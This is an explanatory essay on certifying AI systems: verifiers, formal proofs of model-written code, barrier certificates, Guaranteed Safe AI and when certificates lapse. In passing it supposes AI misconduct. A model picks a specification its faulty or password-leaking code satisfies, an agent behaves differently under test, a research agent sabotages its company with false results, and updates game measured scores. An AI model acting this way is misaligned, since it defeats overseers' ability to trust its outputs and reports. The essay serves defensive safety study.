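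Amit and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning with *self-proving models*, which learn to convince a fixed verifier that their answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier must be sound against every possible model, while researchers measure how often a particular model convinces it over a distribution of inputs. For example, suppose a model is asked for the largest number that divides both 1,001 and 1,547. It answers 91 and also supplies the numbers 2 and −3. The verifier confirms that 91 divides both, and that 2 × 1,547 − 3 × 1,001 = 91. Any number that divides both 1,547 and 1,001 must also divide the left side, and therefore 91, so it can't be larger than 91. If the model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions, the other 10% go to a fallback, but the verifier accepts no wrong answers.

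People have to write such a verifier for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models and similar earlier work all rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies learned ones instead. A learned verifier could check properties nobody can define, such as whether medical advice is sound, but it could make mistakes, as judge models do.

### Proofs about code that a model writes

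Checking a model's output has gone furthest in software. Lean and Rocq are *proof checkers*, programs that read a proof written in a formal language and check each step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones and the model can try again. Models were still poor at this task then. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 3.6% of the proofs on a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, according to *may june 2025 progress in guaranteed safe ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

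The results from late 2026 are much larger in scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, since there are more than 10^150,000,000 of them.

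OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody needs to read these proofs, since Rocq's small core has checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Where a proof needed such a fix, it covers only the repaired version, so a user who has not updated the library has no guarantee.

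The 64 MB size limit is probably the least restrictive assumption. Each proof covers a single-threaded program that contains all the code it needs and runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Most laptops and phones have other kinds of processor, so they run different machine code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly.

The property is also narrow, since a library that decompresses a file into the wrong text without crashing satisfies it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such errors, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. The simplest of four ways to find them with language models worked best, but finding some of these bugs does not prove that none remain. Such a proof requires a written rule, such as the published standard for the zlib compression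 format. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which is related to the libraries, follows that standard.

A specification can itself be wrong, and testing can help reveal the errors. In the same project, Claude produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the around 850 differences were all due to known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because it shows only that the interpreter matches the formal description, not that the description is correct.

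*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the details. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but a sceptic has to read only the 26,000 or so lines they rest on (0.4% as many), which contain the security definitions and a description of the processor. The proofs cover a small program built on Signal's code library, not the whole library, and they leave out key generation, so an attacker who could predict the keys could read the messages without contradicting any of the theorems. To check that the definitions were strict enough to matter, the researchers put two old bugs back into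 test versions and obtained proofs that each one violated a security theorem.

Both projects worked on compiled machine code, as did the security firms Zellic and V12 (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*), so the user does not have to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Proofs have also become cheaper. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a 1,000-line compiler component whose proof took an expert more than a year. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a cost of a few dollars per line for cryptographic code written in Rust.

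As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote one of Anthropic's software kits in Lean and found real bugs, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They point out that a proof about the rewritten version doesn't apply to the original unless the two match. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs. Most software has no original to serve as its specification, but a translation does, because it is correct if it means the same as the original. This let a tool in Theorem's *lf-lean* automatically generate the correctness conditions for 1,276 translations from Rocq into Lean.

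These certificates cover the code, not the model that wrote it, so they are useful even if the model is untrustworthy. But a model that writes the specification as well as the code and the proof can choose a specification that its faulty code satisfies. It could also add a function that sends passwords to a stranger, and a proof that the code never crashes would still be valid. So someone other than the model has to decide what the code must and must not do.

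### Trying again until the checker accepts

When a developer keeps changing a chatbot until it passes a fixed set of test prompts, passing is no longer valid statistical evidence of how the chatbot behaves on other prompts. A sound proof checker does not have this problem, because it never accepts an invalid proof. If an agent submits a million invalid proofs before one passes, the one that passes is still valid.

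In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) measured how much a checker's feedback helps in a small setting. A search program with no neural network repaired logical programs with eight yes-or-no inputs. When the checker returned only "wrong", the search needed 1,094 attempts on average. When the checker also returned an input on which the program failed, the search needed about 10. Both searches ended with the same correct program, so the feedback made the search faster without changing what the checker would accept.

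A judge model gives no such protection. If it accepts 1% of bad outputs, independently each time, an agent that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Lu notes that a learned judge needs its own proof of soundness, which repeated agreement does not provide.

### Pipelines that carry proofs

Most questions people ask a language model have no formal specification, but some steps in the system around it usually do. Koomullil draws a *trust boundary* between the two. On one side, the model reads text and judges, for example, whether a document supports a claim. On the other, a program takes these judgements as given and produces a Lean proof about what follows from them. It could prove, for instance, that claims marked as contradicted make up at most 5% of an answer. Whether the model marked the claims correctly is an empirical question, which the certificate lists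 as a named assumption. The whole system has five such assumptions, each of which depends on a model, a person or how someone collected the data.

In a test on questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, the contradiction check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler embedding-based method would have had to block 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier versions of the test, so the result is weaker evidence than a success on the first attempt would be.

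Koomullil's design lets the model propose actions but not carry them out. Each proposal is a structured request, such as "delete this file", with conditions that must hold before and after the action. One condition might be that the file is inside the project folder. A small program checks the conditions and only then acts. In a simulated file system, this program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil injected and no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions.

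The target was 95%. A proof checker had approved every step, but a third of the unsafe actions still got through because none of the stated conditions ruled them out. A developer could use the program's log to find the missing conditions and add them. A fair test of the improved version would need attacks that the developer had not used to write the new conditions.

### Barrier certificates

Checking actions one at a time can miss a danger that builds up over many permitted steps. For systems that follow known equations, control engineers can rule out such a danger with a *barrier certificate*. This is a function *B* of the system's state that is at most zero in every state where the system can start and positive in every state it must never reach. *B* must also never change from zero or below to positive as the system runs.

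Suppose a neural network controls the heater in a greenhouse where the air outside is at 20 °C. Every minute, the greenhouse loses a tenth of its temperature difference from the outside, and the heater adds *u* degrees, where *u* is between 0 and 5. If the temperature is now *x*, then a minute later it will be

*x* − 0.1(*x* − 20) + *u* = 0.9*x* + 2 + *u*

The greenhouse starts between 20 and 30 degrees and must never exceed 45. Let *B*(*x*) = *x* − 40.

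| Condition | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|
| *B* is at most 0 in every starting state | The temperature starts at 30 or below, so *B* is at most −10 |
| *B* is positive in every forbidden state | Above 45 degrees, *B* is more than 5 |
| If *B* is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 a minute later | True if *u* is at most 38 − 0.9*x* whenever *x* is at most 40 |

If all three hold, the temperature never goes above 40 degrees, however long the system runs. The argument is the same induction that proves insertion sort correct, with "at most 40 degrees" in place of "in order".

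Only the third condition involves the network. Below 36.6 degrees, the heater satisfies it even at full power. At 40 degrees, the heater may add at most 2. The developer therefore has to prove that the network stays within the limit for temperatures between 36.6 and 40 degrees, which is easy with bound propagation because the network has one input. The developer could also install a filter that reduces any request above 38 − 0.9*x* to that value. The third condition then holds for any network, including one that someone has tampered with. This works for the same reason as Koomullil's design, in which a simpler program decides what to do with the model's proposals.

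A suitable barrier *B* is easy to guess in one dimension, but finding one can be very hard for a car in traffic, where the state includes the positions and speeds of everything nearby. Some researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier, then use a verifier to check the three conditions. If the training goes wrong, the check fails, and any function that passes is a valid barrier regardless of how it was found.

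### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to use this structure for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their approach has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. In the greenhouse, it is the equation for the next temperature.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. In the greenhouse, it is the limit of 45 degrees.
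- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the greenhouse, this is the proof of the three conditions.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and represent both risks with known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as the computation grows. The estimate is much weaker than the other two, because it can still be far off when someone has to make a decision.

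Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. A self-driving car's record of a million miles without a failure may not predict its later failure rate, because other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, and the forces on a bridge are far simpler than the effects of a general-purpose AI system.

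The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, began funding this approach in 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Under the original plan, AI would help experts write world models and specifications for particular fields, such as electricity grids, and then produce controllers with proofs that people could check. The AI companies' software proofs of October and November 2026 suggest that the verifier may be the easiest of the three components. Those proofs needed little world modelling, because a processor's manual already describes exactly what each instruction should do.

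### Objections and replies

A specification can leave out a harm that nobody thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise, but point to theoretical proposals for both and suggest defining harm separately for each context. An electricity grid, for example, has known safe limits for the current in each line. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications that a system has learned. Several specifications are less likely to all miss the same harm than a single one is to miss it, though people who write them together may overlook the same things. A learned distribution would have to come from an unverified model, and the verifier was meant to remove the need to trust one.

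Großmann's objection that the world model may be wrong is more serious. Nobody has equations for what people will do after reading a chatbot's answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be imprecise, as in a *conservative over-approximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps much that could not.

In the greenhouse, this reply works only if the allowance for sunshine is small enough. If sunshine might add up to one degree a minute, the developer can lower the heater's limit from 38 − 0.9*x* to 37 − 0.9*x*, and the proof holds for every pattern of sun and cloud. But if the developer is unsure and allows for three degrees a minute, the temperature in the model can climb towards 50 with the heater off. No controller can then be certified, even if the real sun never adds more than one degree a minute. The problem is extreme for a chatbot. A model that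 allows for every possible reaction to a message will include a reader who does something terrible, so the only chatbot that can be certified may be one that never answers.

Critics also doubt that proofs can establish much about physical objects. Software proofs are useful because manufacturers design and test processors to follow their manuals, but nobody designed a greenhouse to follow an equation. Its thermometer can drift, its vents can jam, and someone can light a fire inside. One answer is that the guarantee can be a probability that allows for such events. Dalrymple and colleagues also stress that testing rests on strong assumptions too, above all that the test inputs resemble those in use. A written world model at least lets outsiders look for what it omits, which is a good reason to write one. But a proof based on a bad world model can give a very small probability of harm that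 is completely wrong, and people may stop testing because the figure looks precise.

### How wrong is the world model?

A proof can establish how much error in the world model it can tolerate. Suppose the developer raises the greenhouse barrier to 45 degrees and sets the heater's limit to match. With the heater off at 45 degrees, the temperature a minute later is 0.9 × 45 + 2 = 42.5, so the greenhouse stays safe if heat sources missing from the model add no more than 2.5 degrees a minute. The proof cannot establish whether they ever add more, because that depends on the actual greenhouse.

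For world models that use probabilities, errors can add up at every step. If the model's probability for any outcome of the next step is within ε of the true one, in every situation and for every action, then over *H* steps the true probability of a violation can exceed the model's by at most *H*ε. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model, an agent has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a violation in 1,000 steps. If ε is 0.0001, the true probability is only guaranteed to be at most 10.1%. To limit the extra risk to 0.1%, ε must be one in a million. Even in a single situation, it takes about three million observations to show with 95% confidence that an event the model rules out is that rare.

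These observations also have to come from the situations that the agent will create. An agent that searches for the best plan according to its world model will tend to pick plans that look better in the model than they are, so it may favour situations where the model is wrong. Past records contain few such situations. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that developers should assume that powerful AI will produce unprecedented situations.

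A monitor can compare each prediction with what happens and switch to a fallback when the gap gets too large. In the greenhouse, it could turn off the heater and open the vents after one minute in which conditions differ too much from the prediction. This doesn't help if the first unexpected outcome is irreversible.

Physics sometimes sets a limit that does not depend on past data. For example, the area of the glass and the strength of sunlight limit how fast the sun can heat a greenhouse, even on a day hotter than any on record. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how people, companies or other AI systems will respond to an agent's actions, or how to bound the error of a world model that has to include them.

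## Combining certificates and deciding whether one still holds

Guarantees about a system are usually partial, such as a limit on unusual requests, a record of tests without failures and a figure for the judge's reliability. Someone has to combine them into a single number, then notice when a change to the system or its users makes that number out of date.

### Adding up the parts

Suppose the retailer is 97.5% confident that at most 0.1% of requests to its chatbot are uncovered, meaning that they fall outside the certified domain but the monitor accepts them. A random sample of about 3,700 requests, none of them uncovered, would support this limit. Suppose also that the judge catches at least 90% of real failures, and that it flagged none of the chatbot's replies to 20,000 random requests from inside the domain.

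| Step | Calculation | Needs independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Detected failures inside the domain | 1 − 0.025^(1/20,000) ≈ 0.018% | Yes, between the 20,000 test requests |
| All failures inside the domain | 0.018% ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.02% | No |
| Failures on any request | 0.1% + 0.02% = 0.12% | No |
| Confidence in that total | 100% − 2.5% − 2.5% = 95% | No |
| At least one failure in 40 requests | 40 × 0.12% = 4.8% | No |

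The third step is the coverage formula from earlier, and it again assumes that the fallback never fails. The additions don't require independence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Assuming independence would only lower the figure for 40 requests from 4.8% to 4.7%. If failures tend to cluster, the chance of seeing any in 40 requests is also below 4.8%. The confidence stays at 95% for all 40 requests because they depend on the same two limits. But each request must still come from the distribution that the retailer sampled, so the bound doesn't cover a customer who keeps rewording a question until the chatbot fails.

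Multiplying probabilities requires independence. If two judges each catch 90% of failures, together they miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Asking one judge many times has the same weakness, because a judge that always misreads a certain phrase will misread it on every run. Lu proves that if a randomised check is right at least two-thirds of the time on every case, the majority of *N* independent runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−*N*/18), or 0.4% for 101 runs. Lu points out that this bound does not cover correlated calls to a judge.

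The 90% is the weakest of the three figures because it came without a confidence level. If the retailer measured it on known failures, that measurement could be wrong too, and the permitted 5% chance of error has to cover three limits instead of two. Splitting it equally among them raises the total from 0.12% to about 0.13%, and the judge would have to catch 39 out of 39 known failures. Those failures are hard to find, because they should resemble the ones this chatbot makes, and it has just passed 20,000 tests without producing any.

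A certificate for the judge's overall accuracy, like the one in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, cannot fill this gap. If 0.02% of replies are failures, a judge that approves every reply is right 99.98% of the time but catches none of the failures.

Most of the total comes from uncovered requests, so ten times as many tests would lower it only from 0.12% to 0.10%.

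### What ends a certificate

The certificate for a judge assumes no change in the weights of the model that writes the replies, its method of choosing tokens, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the distribution of users' prompts. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, but the developer does not always have to redo all the work.

| Change | What to redo |
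|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Repeat the tests and any proof about the weights, and measure the judge on the new replies |
| Quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) | The same, using the compressed version exactly as customers will receive it |
| New system prompt | Repeat the tests and the judge's measurement; a proof survives only if its domain included the new prompt |
| New tools | Extend the property to the new actions and the domain to whatever the tools return, then repeat everything |
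| Changed users | Measure the uncovered share again and repeat the sampled tests; a proof for every input in a region still holds |
| Bug in the verifier | Rerun the corrected verifier, or pass its saved proofs to a separate checker |

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data are harmless. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 8,000 medical consultations. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its medical accuracy hardly changed. A certificate that the model complies with at most 15% of such requests would have been true before the training and badly wrong afterwards. The automated judge may also need to be rechecked, since *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can write incoherent replies, which automated judges don't assess reliably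 for safety.

Quantising a model to save memory can make it refuse less often, and many developers would miss this because they check only that the compressed model still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while text quality fell by about two points at most and sometimes rose. The damage depended heavily on the compression method. With the three mildest formats, no model's refusal rate moved by more than three points. Kadadekar also proposes a quick first check that measures how much the wording of refusals has changed. It flagged all ten versions that had lost refusals for full testing and cleared 23 of the other 35, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new ones.

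A model with the same weights can behave differently if the provider changes how it runs. While writing, a language model keeps a *key-value cache*, a store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, which providers often compress. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that a 4-bit cache made Mistral-7B comply with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, though its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. A Qwen model complied with 30.3% of the requests it had previously refused when using one common 8-bit format, and 7.1% when using another. So a certificate that identifies the system only by its weights, or even by its weights and "8-bit cache", omits details that can affect whether the model refuses harmful requests.

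Changing the hardware can affect whether a proof still holds, because another computer may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes this problem for deployed networks.

A new prompt can have a large effect, as peralice's experiment with one added line showed. The closest evidence on tools concerns *scaffolds*, programs that call a model several times to complete a task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and through three scaffolds. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual effects were much larger. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by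 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The models did not necessarily become less safe, because the scaffold often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that this alone can move a score by 5 to 20 points. A developer who relied on the original score would have to repeat the test in either case, because nobody could predict from it whether a given model's score would rise or fall.

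### Systems that modify themselves

People make the changes above, and they can schedule new tests. An agent that rewrites its own code could change many times a day, so it would help to know in advance whether a certified property will still hold after the next change.

An update rule turns each version of a system into the next. In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita proved that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can determine for every system whether the old and new versions agree, meaning that both have the certified property or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to "agrees with its successor", which is itself a property of what a program computes.

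The paper then claims that the question stays undecidable even if we already know that the current version is safe. This does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program has the property if it answers every input, but the rule only produces programs that answer at most one input. So if we know that the current version has the property, we also know that the next one will not.

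The claim is, however, true for other update rules. A rule could turn a harmless agent into the program from the earlier halting argument, which runs some program Q silently and then prints a forbidden sixteen-digit number. Predicting whether the next version is safe would then mean solving the halting problem.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a similar limit for an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. A proposed program can run a built-in copy of the gate on its own code, then fail if the gate accepts and succeed if the gate rejects. The gate is wrong either way, but if it rejects, the only consequence is a missed improvement. The theorem therefore rules out a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else, but it does not rule out a cautious gate that never accepts a bad update.

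Limiting the length of each test run and the number of proposals removes the paradox, because the gate can then run every test, but the guarantee covers only what happens within those limits. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each update raises the measured score and lowers the true score. For example, if each test stops after 1,000 steps, every new version could do slightly better before that point and slightly more harm after it.

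### Fixed update rules

All these theorems are about unrestricted changes, so one way to avoid them is to restrict the changes. Suppose a filter multiplies the number of suspicious words in a message by a weight *w*, currently 2, and blocks the message if the result is at least 3. It must block a known attack with two such words, which requires *w* to be at least 1.5, and accept a harmless message with one, which requires *w* to be below 3. Retraining may move *w* anywhere between 1.5 and 2.9. If retraining gives 3.4, the program uses 2.9 instead.

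*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) does this for neural networks. It uses interval bounds as a verifier does, but lets the weights vary instead of the inputs, and searches for a large box of weights in which accuracy on the original task stays above a chosen level. Within that box, the guarantee holds for any training method and any new data, including data from an attacker. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error, using a specification that labels certain actions in certain situations as unsafe.

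This approach makes retraining less flexible. Interval bounds get looser with depth, so the early layers of a deep network can end up almost frozen. In their experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the embeddings unchanged and retrained only one linear layer on top, to recognise hate speech or the sentiment of a review. The certificate covers average accuracy on the old task, with an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, that allowance is about 1.2 percentage points.

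Another approach limits the size of an update. If a system satisfies a property with margin *m*, and moving the weights by a distance of 1 reduces that margin by at most *L*, every update smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tried this on GPT-2 with updates to 147,456 parameters and accepted 35.2% of the safe updates. *L* was only estimated at that size, so the test did not prove that the accepted updates were safe. Scrivens had proven values of *L* only for updates to at most 17,408 parameters.

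Regulators already have a use for such methods. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines let medical device makers plan model updates only if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

### Certifying each version again

The other option is to check each new version before it acts. Gumbau Mezquita warns that the system runs uncertified if the new version starts work while the verifier is still running, and describes halting the system as the remedy. A company can often avoid both the uncertified period and the halt by keeping the old, certified version in service until the check is complete. This doesn't help if the old version has a dangerous flaw that the update was meant to fix.

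Repeated checks also have to divide one total error probability among them, as Jawad and colleagues did for 20 versions of a judge's instructions. With 20 versions of the system and 95% confidence overall, each check needs about 6,000 clean samples for a limit of 0.1%, instead of the 3,000 that a single check needs. For an endless series, the *n*th version can have an error probability of 5%/(*n*(*n* + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. The hundredth version then needs about 12,200 samples, which is practical if each test takes few resources. Lu adds that choosing a successor by its score requires an allowance for the difference between tests and use.

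A gate that judges updates by a fixed score, without new tests, does much worse than a sound verifier. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the gate may wrongly accept only one unsafe update in a million. Scrivens calculates that the gate can then accept at most about 87 of a million safe updates, whereas a sound verifier that recognises half of them accepts 500,000. The result depends heavily on how much the curves overlap, and if their centres are three standard deviations apart, the same formula gives a limit of about 40,000 safe updates.

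### Assurance cases

After a few updates, it is easy to lose track of which evidence supports which claim. An *assurance case*, also called a safety case, is a written argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Part of the retailer's could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of requests are uncovered | 3,700 requests from October | Customers still ask similar things |
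| The judge would flag at most 0.018% of replies inside the domain | 20,000 clean tests | The chatbot has not changed and does not behave differently in tests |
| The judge catches at least 90% of failures | Replies with known failures | The chatbot's own failures resemble these |

If the retailer adds a product line, the first assumption may no longer hold, and the staff can see which figure to measure again. The format does not guarantee that the assumptions are true, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough.

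In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a sketch of a much more ambitious case, about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debates, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The argument needs four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. The sketch lists open research problems, so it is a plan for an argument and not yet a certificate. The proposed support for the third claim is further training during use, but that changes the agent's weights, so tests of the original agent would not cover later versions.

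### A checklist for a reader handed a certificate

1. Compare the system it names with the one now running, including the prompt, tools, numerical precision and serving software.
2. Look for an output that satisfies the property but that you would still object to.
3. Ask what share of last month's requests fell outside the domain, and what happened to them.
4. Add up the chances of error behind the separate limits and check that the stated confidence allows for them all.
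5. Wherever someone has multiplied probabilities, ask for evidence that the events are independent.
6. Find out whose failures the judge's catch rate comes from.
7. Ask which changes end the certificate, who watches for them, and what the system does until someone has issued a new one.
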